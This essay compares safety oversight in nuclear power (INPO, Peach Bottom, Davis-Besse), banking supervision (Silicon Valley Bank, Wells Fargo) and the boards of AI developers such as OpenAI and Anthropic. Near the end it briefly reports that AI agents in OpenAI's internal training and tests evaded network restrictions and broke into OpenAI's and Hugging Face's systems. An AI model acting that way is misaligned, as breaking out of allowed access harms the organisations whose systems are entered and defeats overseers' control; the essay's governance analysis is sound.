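INPO had influence by 1988, but it had depended on the NRC to get it. The executives had mostly resisted INPO's criticism while the plant was running. The directors asked for Pate's opinion after the NRC had closed the plant, and they could not reopen it without the NRC's consent. INPO told the directors that the trouble started at headquarters, when their own executives were blaming the plant. The NRC had reached a similar view, but Pate could compare the company with every other utility in the country.

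Pate's letter also warned against too much oversight. The company planned to add several groups of independent monitors, including outside experts to advise a board committee. Pate thought that together they would undermine the managers who were supposed to be in charge. He noted the irony that the General Electric engineers, whom the operators resented, had probably made the operators behave worse. But those engineers were also the ones who told the NRC what was happening, and without them the sleeping might have continued for much longer.

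### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio, the central bodies missed damage to the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracked nozzles in the vessel's lid, or head, and the acid ate a football-sized hole in the steel. When workers found the hole in early 2002, only a thin layer of metal was holding back the cooling water. According to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, the result could have been worse than Three Mile Island if that layer had burst.

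According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded nine years earlier, in 1993, that staff would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did serious damage, and the NRC had agreed. Peer inspectors are badly placed to correct a mistake like this, because they come from plants where everyone believes the same thing.

An NRC task force concluded that the company could have prevented the damage. According to the summary of its findings in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the company, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up what they knew from other plants. The company had not paid enough attention to safety problems, and the NRC had not put together information it already had.

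Money influenced both the company and its regulator. Lochbaum says that managers repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. In autumn 2001 NRC staff were worried enough about corrosion to draft an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held it back, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

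By November 2002, months after workers found the hole, INPO had frankly told utilities in a confidential report that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem. The public found out because someone leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

The task force's main findings concern the company as a whole rather than its directors in particular. INPO's later *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* explicitly include boards, applying to everyone "from the board of directors to the individual contributor". This makes directors responsible for safety, but it doesn't help them find out that managers have put off cleaning a reactor head. Pate could brief Philadelphia Electric's directors because INPO's inspectors had seen what was wrong there, but they had not seen the problems at Davis-Besse. The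 NRC reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant before it was satisfied, in 2009, that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems.

### Why the utilities cooperated

Shared blame is the usual explanation for INPO's success. People who read about a nuclear accident seldom care which company owned the reactor. Three Mile Island stopped the American industry from growing for about three decades, and the Fukushima accident in Japan contributed to Germany's decision to close its reactors. A utility therefore has good reason to pay for inspections of its neighbour's plant. Rees argues that utilities did not always see this. Each behaved like an "island unto itself" before 1979, he writes, and they came together only after Three Mile Island.

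A shared reputation is not enough without a strong regulator. The oil spill commission gives an example from the electricity industry. Utilities that had opposed federal and state rules on coal ash relied on their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency refrained from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

The oil companies shared a reputation too, but their main standard-setting body, the American Petroleum Institute, was also their chief lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The commission thought a safety institute for oil would have to be separate from the lobbyists.

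Nuclear utilities could also share their failures more easily than oil companies could. They ran a few known reactor designs at fixed sites, so an engineer from another company was unlikely to discover a valuable secret. Michael Bromwich, then the federal regulator of offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might resist inspections that revealed technical information to their rivals. Oil executives also wanted assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

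INPO's members had another advantage at the start, because most were regional monopolies. They sold electricity in their own territory, and regulators set their prices largely to cover their costs. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing any customers.

### What happened when the plants began to compete

This last condition changed in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

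*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing how safety changed at the plants that were sold and at those that were not over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected every plant, such as a new NRC rule. Hausman found no sign that safety had deteriorated, and some evidence that it had improved. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less frequent at the plants that were sold, and workers received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found that the same plants were producing considerably more electricity.

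Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market an owner earned large profits while its reactor was running and nothing while it was shut down. Jeff Place of INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. A monopoly that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about these losses.

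The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in research on emergency shutdowns and found a much weaker effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether competition made the plants safer, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

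These studies count small events because there have been too few disasters to count. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and might not apply to an owner who expects to shut a plant soon and so has little reason to pay for repairs. Competition also changed little about the plants' technology or the electricity they sold, so the new owners could compete on price while still sharing what they knew about safety.

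INPO's effect is harder to measure. The oil spill commission reports that emergency shutdowns fell significantly over three decades and that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. But every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was changing its rules during the same years.

### The newcomers of 2026

New companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build smaller reactors, and several are reluctant to join INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small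 reactors. That is reasonable, since INPO's methods developed around large conventional plants. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to become a member of INPO (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

The NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and says INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His argument is weakest for companies that stay outside INPO. Cutting inspections is risky even for members, because executives at Peach Bottom resisted INPO's intrusive reviews until the NRC closed the plant.

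### The nuclear model for AI

Several writers on AI governance have borrowed from the nuclear industry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison appealing because training a frontier model takes so much expensive and visible hardware that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, fewer than the 26 utilities that ran American reactors in 2010. But governments would lead the institutions Belfield proposes, and could deny advanced chips to anyone who refused to comply. Proposals for self-regulatory organisations for AI are closer to INPO.

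The oil spill commission's doubts about copying INPO also apply to AI. Frontier developers change their methods quickly and guard them from one another. A visiting engineer from a rival company might learn how to build a better model as well as a safer one. The financial incentives also differ, because a reactor owner loses money as soon as an unsafe plant stops running, whereas an AI company may earn more by releasing a model before it finishes testing.

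The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims to need electricity urgently have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider long-established safety principles, including the rule that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

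## Banks: federal supervisors and the boards of competing companies

Federal examiners have visited banks since the 1860s, and banks have competed for customers throughout that time. American nuclear plants, by contrast, were mostly regional monopolies when their owners began inspecting one another. Banking is probably the longest-running case of central bodies overseeing the boards of private companies that must also satisfy shareholders.

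Several public agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own most large banks, along with the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and takes over banks that fail. The states also supervise the banks they charter. Unlike stockbrokers, banks do not also have an industry-funded self-regulator.

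Shareholders elect a bank's directors and profit when the bank grows. If it fails, depositors and the insurance fund may bear much of the loss. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank gives a similar reason for supervision: the aims of boards and managers are "not perfectly aligned with those of the public". Supervisors assess how well directors and managers control the bank's risks but do not run the bank.

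### What the law asks of a bank's board

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act required large banking companies to have a risk committee of directors. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, known as Regulation YY, an independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex company. The committee approves the main risk policies and oversees how managers carry them out. The chief risk officer reports directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive, so that the chief executive can't control everything the directors hear. At companies with $100 billion or more in assets, the full board must also approve each year how much liquidity risk to accept, which is the risk of running short of cash when depositors withdraw their money.

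The OCC issued its "heightened standards" in 2014 for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) explains that the standards cover both the design of a bank's risk controls and the board's oversight of them. A bank needs three "lines of defence": the business units that take the risks, an independent risk department that checks them, and internal auditors who check both. The board approves a written statement of how much risk the bank will take, including limits managers must not exceed.

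In its *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), the Federal Reserve expects directors of holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets to set a clear strategy, tell managers what information they need, hold them to account, protect the independence of risk staff and auditors, and recruit capable members. Debevoise's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) notes that the Federal Reserve tried to separate the directors' job from the managers' more clearly than before. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners use it when they rate a company's governance.

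Directors must also respond to examiners' findings. When a finding is serious, supervisors can require the board to write its own plan to address it, or to approve the managers' plan and its deadlines.

### From a private warning to closure

Examiners talk to the managers of a large bank throughout the year, and their mildest measure is to raise a concern in conversation or in a written advisory. They issue formal findings for more important concerns. A "matter requiring attention" gives the bank a reasonable time to fix a problem. A "matter requiring immediate attention" covers serious threats to the bank's safety, significant breaches of the law, and earlier criticisms that the bank has neglected. A finding normally stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has corrected the problem.

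Supervisors also rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Large holding companies receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under the rules in force when Silicon Valley Bank failed, a rating of "Deficient-1" on any of the three meant that the company no longer counted as well managed, which restricted its expansion. The Federal Reserve also presumed that supervisors would follow such a rating with a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement listing what the company must fix.

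Supervisors' ratings and letters to banks are normally confidential, and a director who leaks a letter can face criminal penalties. There is a good reason for this secrecy, because news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. But shareholders and depositors can't press directors about problems they don't know exist.

Formal orders are usually public. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, limit its growth, or remove directors and executives for serious misconduct. As a last resort, the authority that chartered the bank can close it and hand it to the FDIC, and shareholders usually lose their investment. Private warnings work best when directors believe supervisors will go on to use these stronger powers.

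### Silicon Valley Bank's board

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies. Its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of it into long-term securities, which lose market value when interest rates rise. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

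The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with a breach by changing their model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay in the bank. Around the same time they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Managers were slow to arrange more borrowing capacity, and they switched to less cautious assumptions in the tests.

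On 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and its California counterpart sent the directors a joint letter about their oversight. No board member had experience managing risk at a large financial institution. The risk committee had not met privately with the chief risk officer. Although the chief risk officer and the chief auditor formally had a direct line to the directors, the risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive's opinion of them. The internal auditors had also left the risk department out of their plans for both 2020 and 2021.

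For much of 2022, the bank had no one serving as chief risk officer. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that Laura Izurieta stopped performing the role in April and that her successor took over in December. Interest rates rose steeply during those months.

At Peach Bottom, the chief executive could filter which of the inspectors' warnings reached the other directors, but Silicon Valley Bank's directors received the supervisors' letter directly. They still depended on managers for most of their information about the bank's finances, and the managers' updates did not properly highlight the liquidity problem until November 2022. But the directors had not pressed for better reports, and according to the Federal Reserve's review, they often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise.

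They also paid executives to take risks. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the same review, reports that bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns. Executives had failed to build the risk programme that a large bank needs, but this did not affect their pay. The chair of the compensation committee told supervisors that the committee had decided not to cut bonuses because it feared executives would leave, since rival banks already paid more.

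A board that ties managers' pay to risk before its competitors do may well lose good managers. A central body is better placed to solve this problem because it can set one rule for every bank, which would weaken a board's excuse for not acting. Dodd-Frank required six federal agencies to write such a rule. They issued proposals in 2011 and 2016 but had not finished when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

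### What the supervisors knew

Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity strong. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $62 billion in August 2019, so it stayed with a small team whose examiners mostly worked on smaller and simpler banks. The hours they spent on it fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020.

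The holding company passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021, and the San Francisco Reserve Bank replaced its supervisory team of about eight people with a new team of about 20. The new team soon saw that controls had not kept up with growth, and by that autumn it was considering a "Deficient-1" rating for governance. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that they did not yet have enough evidence for the downgrade, partly because their colleagues had rated the same company satisfactory a few months earlier.

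The table compares what supervisors and directors knew or did from then on.

| Date | Supervisors | The bank's directors and managers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | Learned that their liquidity planning was below standard |
| May 2022 | Found the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit ineffective | Directors heard the findings and received a letter with deadlines of 31 August |
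| July–August 2022 | Rated governance "Deficient-1" but capital and liquidity satisfactory, then began planning a memorandum of understanding | Directors heard the ratings on 21 July and in August proposed linking pay to risk |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate models | Directors received updates that properly highlighted the liquidity problem |
| December 2022 | San Francisco staff told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | A new chief risk officer took over |
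| January 2023 | Agreed to lower the rating for interest-rate risk | The compensation committee approved bonuses for 2022 |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff used the bank as an example when they briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates | Pay reforms were still at an early stage |
| 10 March 2023 | The memorandum was still a draft | Some executives and staff received cash bonuses on the day the bank failed |

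Everyone involved knew something about the problems. Supervisors had found the board weak ten months before the failure, and the directors had promised reforms. But the satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity gave the directors some reason to think they had time. The governors' briefing in February ended with plans to train staff and raise awareness in the industry.

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Thirteen concerned technology, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, the most dangerous problem. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled this risk as early as 2020, but at first they raised these only as advisories or spoken observations. The number of findings therefore does not show that supervisors had understood the danger.

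The memorandum of understanding took more than seven months to prepare because the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two divisions of the Federal Reserve Board and the California regulator all had to work on it. The Reserve Bank had the authority to change ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. Those staff also graded the Reserve Bank's supervision, which included decisions they had taken part in. They rated it "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank.

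On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March.

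Even if supervisors had issued the memorandum sooner in 2022, it might not have saved the bank. Rising rates had already reduced the value of its securities by then, and selling them would have turned paper losses into real ones. Supervisors had a better chance to save it in 2020 or 2021, while rates were low and deposits were still arriving, but they rated the bank satisfactory then.

### Two reviews of the same failure

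Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the 2023 review. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges the short timetable and the benefit of hindsight. The review blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also the looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, when Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, was in charge. Staff interviewed for the review said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. According to the review, the bank would have had about 9 per cent too few liquid assets under the older rules in December 2022, and would have had to address the shortfall.

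Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a second review from a consultancy, Starling. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports its preliminary finding that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" and confusion about who could make decisions, and it cleared both the 2018 changes and Quarles. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected to Starling's ties to Quarles, accused the review of trying to "rewrite history". Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it is more a new reading of the old evidence than an independent check.

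The two reviews agree more than the politicians do. Barr's staff had also found that no formal policy required supervisors to gather extra evidence and that decisions by consensus were slow. The reviews differ on why examiners were so cautious. Examiners' memories are weak evidence, since people explaining a failure have a reason to blame instructions from above. The change of threshold is better evidence for Barr's side because it does not depend on anyone's memory. According to his review, the change kept the bank out of the large-bank programme for at least three years.

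### Why the limit on Wells Fargo's growth worked

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered the bank not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management. Janet Yellen, then chair, said the order would ensure that the bank "will not expand until it is able" to do so safely (Better Markets, *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo*, 2025). The bank also had to replace three directors (ICBA, *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

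The conditions covered the board's effectiveness as well as the bank's controls, and Wells Fargo (2025) needed an outside review of the work. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years. The rest of the order stayed in force until the bank showed that its improvements were effective and completed a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order in March 2026.

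Directors and shareholders could easily see how expensive the limit was. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. A bank can pay a fine once and treat it as a cost of doing business, but under the limit Wells Fargo fell further behind its competitors every year that it failed to satisfy the Federal Reserve. The bank's shares rose sharply when the restriction ended, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), and the bank announced a special award for its employees.

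The order also made clear what the directors had to do to get the limit lifted. Waiting for the Federal Reserve to lose interest would not have worked, because its chair, Jerome Powell, had promised that only a vote of the full Board would end the limit. Wells Fargo's shareholders wanted better controls because growth depended on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, the supervisors' criticisms were private, and the bank could keep growing while it worked on them.

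This is one case, and the growth limit was not the only pressure on Wells Fargo. The bank was under several other public orders, and it brought in a new chief executive in 2019. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the end of the last order left the bank with none for the first time in at least 15 years. The limit may also have been too weak. Warren and Representative Maxine Waters pointed to further compliance failures in a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, and wanted the Federal Reserve to break up the bank.

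A growth limit also suits only some companies. Wells Fargo was profitable and had millions of ordinary depositors, so it could survive years of public criticism. By late 2022 Silicon Valley Bank was already shrinking, and a public order might have started the run a few months earlier. A limit in 2020 would have been safer and more useful, since the bank's controls could not keep up with its growth. But supervisors would have had to impose it on a popular, fast-growing company they had just rated satisfactory.

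### Narrower supervision in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. This would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*. The OCC argues that it should concentrate on the banks that could do the most damage and let smaller ones design controls that suit them. Silicon Valley Bank's failure complicates this argument. The bank had a state charter, so the OCC's standards never applied to it, but its holding company had only $212 billion in assets, and its failure was serious enough for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to step in together two days later.

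The OCC and the FDIC then changed what examiners must show before they act. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) describes a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. To take formal action over an unsafe practice, examiners must show that it has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to do so, or that it presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. To issue a matter requiring attention, they must show that such harm has occurred or could reasonably be expected, or that the bank has broken a banking law. Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which requires no action plan or report to the board. The rule did not change directors' personal liability. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance.

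Bowman argues that examiners let minor procedural faults distract them from material financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank's record partly supports her. A board facing 13 findings on technology and data and one on interest rates could easily misjudge which mattered most, and so could its supervisors. If examiners raise fewer findings, directors may take each one more seriously.

The same record also shows a danger in relying on informal observations. Supervisors had warned the bank in advisories and conversations about its weak management of interest-rate risk, and the bank did not fix it. Under the new rule, directors might never hear of a similar warning. The findings of May 2022 would also have been harder to justify, because the inexperienced board and badly designed bonuses had not yet caused any financial loss and supervisors still thought the bank had enough capital. Examiners could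 have argued that harm was foreseeable, but they would have had to convince colleagues who already found it hard to agree. The bank's shortfall in its liquidity tests would have been simpler to act on because it broke Regulation YY.

Bowman also plans to raise the Federal Reserve's own asset thresholds and adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. The adjustment is reasonable in itself, since a fixed threshold catches more banks each year even if none has become riskier. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst quoted by The Standard, welcomes it because banks would no longer face stricter rules "simply because they grow in line with the economy". But Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, and a threshold based only on size gives supervisors little warning of a bank growing that fast, whether or not the threshold rises with inflation.

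Other changes are meant to make supervisors act sooner. Besides reorganising supervision into five regions, Bowman has introduced monthly reports in which examiners can take unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she defended the restructuring in testimony published on 30 November. The monthly reports should make a concern raised in San Francisco more likely to reach Washington. However, Bowman has also reduced the number of supervisory staff, and senior officials had already received a written warning about Silicon Valley Bank's withdrawals in December 2022, three months before it failed.

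## The boards that oversee individual AI developers

American AI companies have had no supervisor comparable to bank examiners, who can limit a bank's growth or remove its directors, so more depends on the companies' own boards. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for an independent board committee, among other things. Google belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, so the directors responsible for them sit on the parent companies' boards.

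All six boards can replace the chief executive or order managers to hold back a model. The companies differ in who chooses the directors and who usually decides about a model.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who holds voting control | Who normally decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation, for board seats | Executives, though a committee of the Foundation can halt a release |
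| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and shareholders the rest | The seven co-founders, on most matters other than the trust's seats | The chief executive and a safety officer, with board and trust approval in some cases |
| Alphabet | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Executives, with advice from internal safety councils |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | Executives |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders | Elon Musk | Executives |
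| Nvidia | Shareholders | Nobody | Executives |

### What the law asks of directors

Directors must inform themselves before they decide, and they must put the company's interests ahead of their own. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives them wide discretion within those limits. Courts rarely overturn a decision that independent directors made carefully and in good faith. An ordinary company's board can therefore delay a profitable model because it fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The delay is harder to defend in court if the board admits to giving up profit for the public's sake. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at craigslist, the classified advertising site, because the directors had openly put the site's community ahead of the company's value to shareholders.

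OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that directors of such a company can pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people it affects and a public purpose written into its charter. This status does more to protect a cautious board than to restrain a reckless one. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over how the directors balance these interests, and at a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

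Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later Delaware cases, directors can be personally liable if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, so most of these claims fail. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company sold little except ice cream, but its board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Two years later a Delaware judge allowed a claim over how Boeing's directors had monitored the safety of the 737 Max, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

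Models are as central to an AI developer as ice cream was to Blue Bell. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that a board might need to know about. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A court applying *Caremark* would ask whether the directors had made a good-faith effort to hear about such problems, not whether the engineers should have understood sooner.

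The duty is strongest where a company may be breaking the law, because courts usually leave ordinary business risks to the directors' judgement. This limited its use while few laws covered AI safety, but California's SB 53 may extend it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that a large developer can now face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

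### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and no investor could elect or remove a director. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave almost no details.

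Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

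OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove Sam Altman, but they had no explanation that the staff would accept and no powerful ally. When Philadelphia Electric's directors asked for an outside opinion of their executives in 1987, the nuclear regulator had already closed the company's Peach Bottom plant and would not let it reopen without better management. Nobody outside OpenAI could reinforce its board's decision in the same way, and Microsoft, the company's main source of money and computing power, was helping Altman.

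We can learn less from this episode about safety decisions. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion after losing trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. But Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors could not have delayed OpenAI's most important product, because nobody had told them it was coming.

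### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised so that it could raise capital more easily. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. At the time the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation controls the Group through a special right to appoint and remove its directors, so it does not need a majority of the shares.

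The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, and could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. They let it go ahead in return for commitments about how OpenAI would run itself:

- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it.
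- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the whole organisation develops and releases models.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and cannot be a director of the Group, but can attend the Group's board meetings and see its information.
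- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment is stronger than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance profit against other interests. The committee's power to halt a release is also unusually explicit. Most central bodies in the earlier cases could refuse approval or give advice, but few could stop something that management thought complied with the rules.

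The separation between the Foundation and the Group is less convincing. In October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The commitments gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, counting the committee's chair, were not on the Group's board. Even then, most of the people supervising the Group could be its own directors, which invites something close to the old objection that an officer cannot oversee himself. The Foundation also funds its charitable work from its stake in the Group, so a long delay to a profitable model could cost it money.

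A stock market listing would add pressure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the first formal step in June 2026 but had not decided when to list. In May, Elon Musk lost a lawsuit to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the new structure serves the charity's purpose.

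### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose a different design because its founders wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of shares that only the trust can hold. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages and was to cover a majority of the board within four years. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Weinberg, a business reporter, writes that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, and often attend board meetings.

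Investors cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees for being too cautious. This solves a problem that worried the Massachusetts charities committee in 1859, that governors would replace trustees for party reasons. The drawback is that nobody outside the trust can easily replace inattentive trustees, and inattention was a common complaint about the asylum boards in Illinois.

The trust had also been slow to use its main power, which was to fill a majority of the board's seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, listed the directors in early October 2026. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister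 Daniela, the company's president. With one seat empty, the board could split three to three, and Amodei had the power to break a tie.

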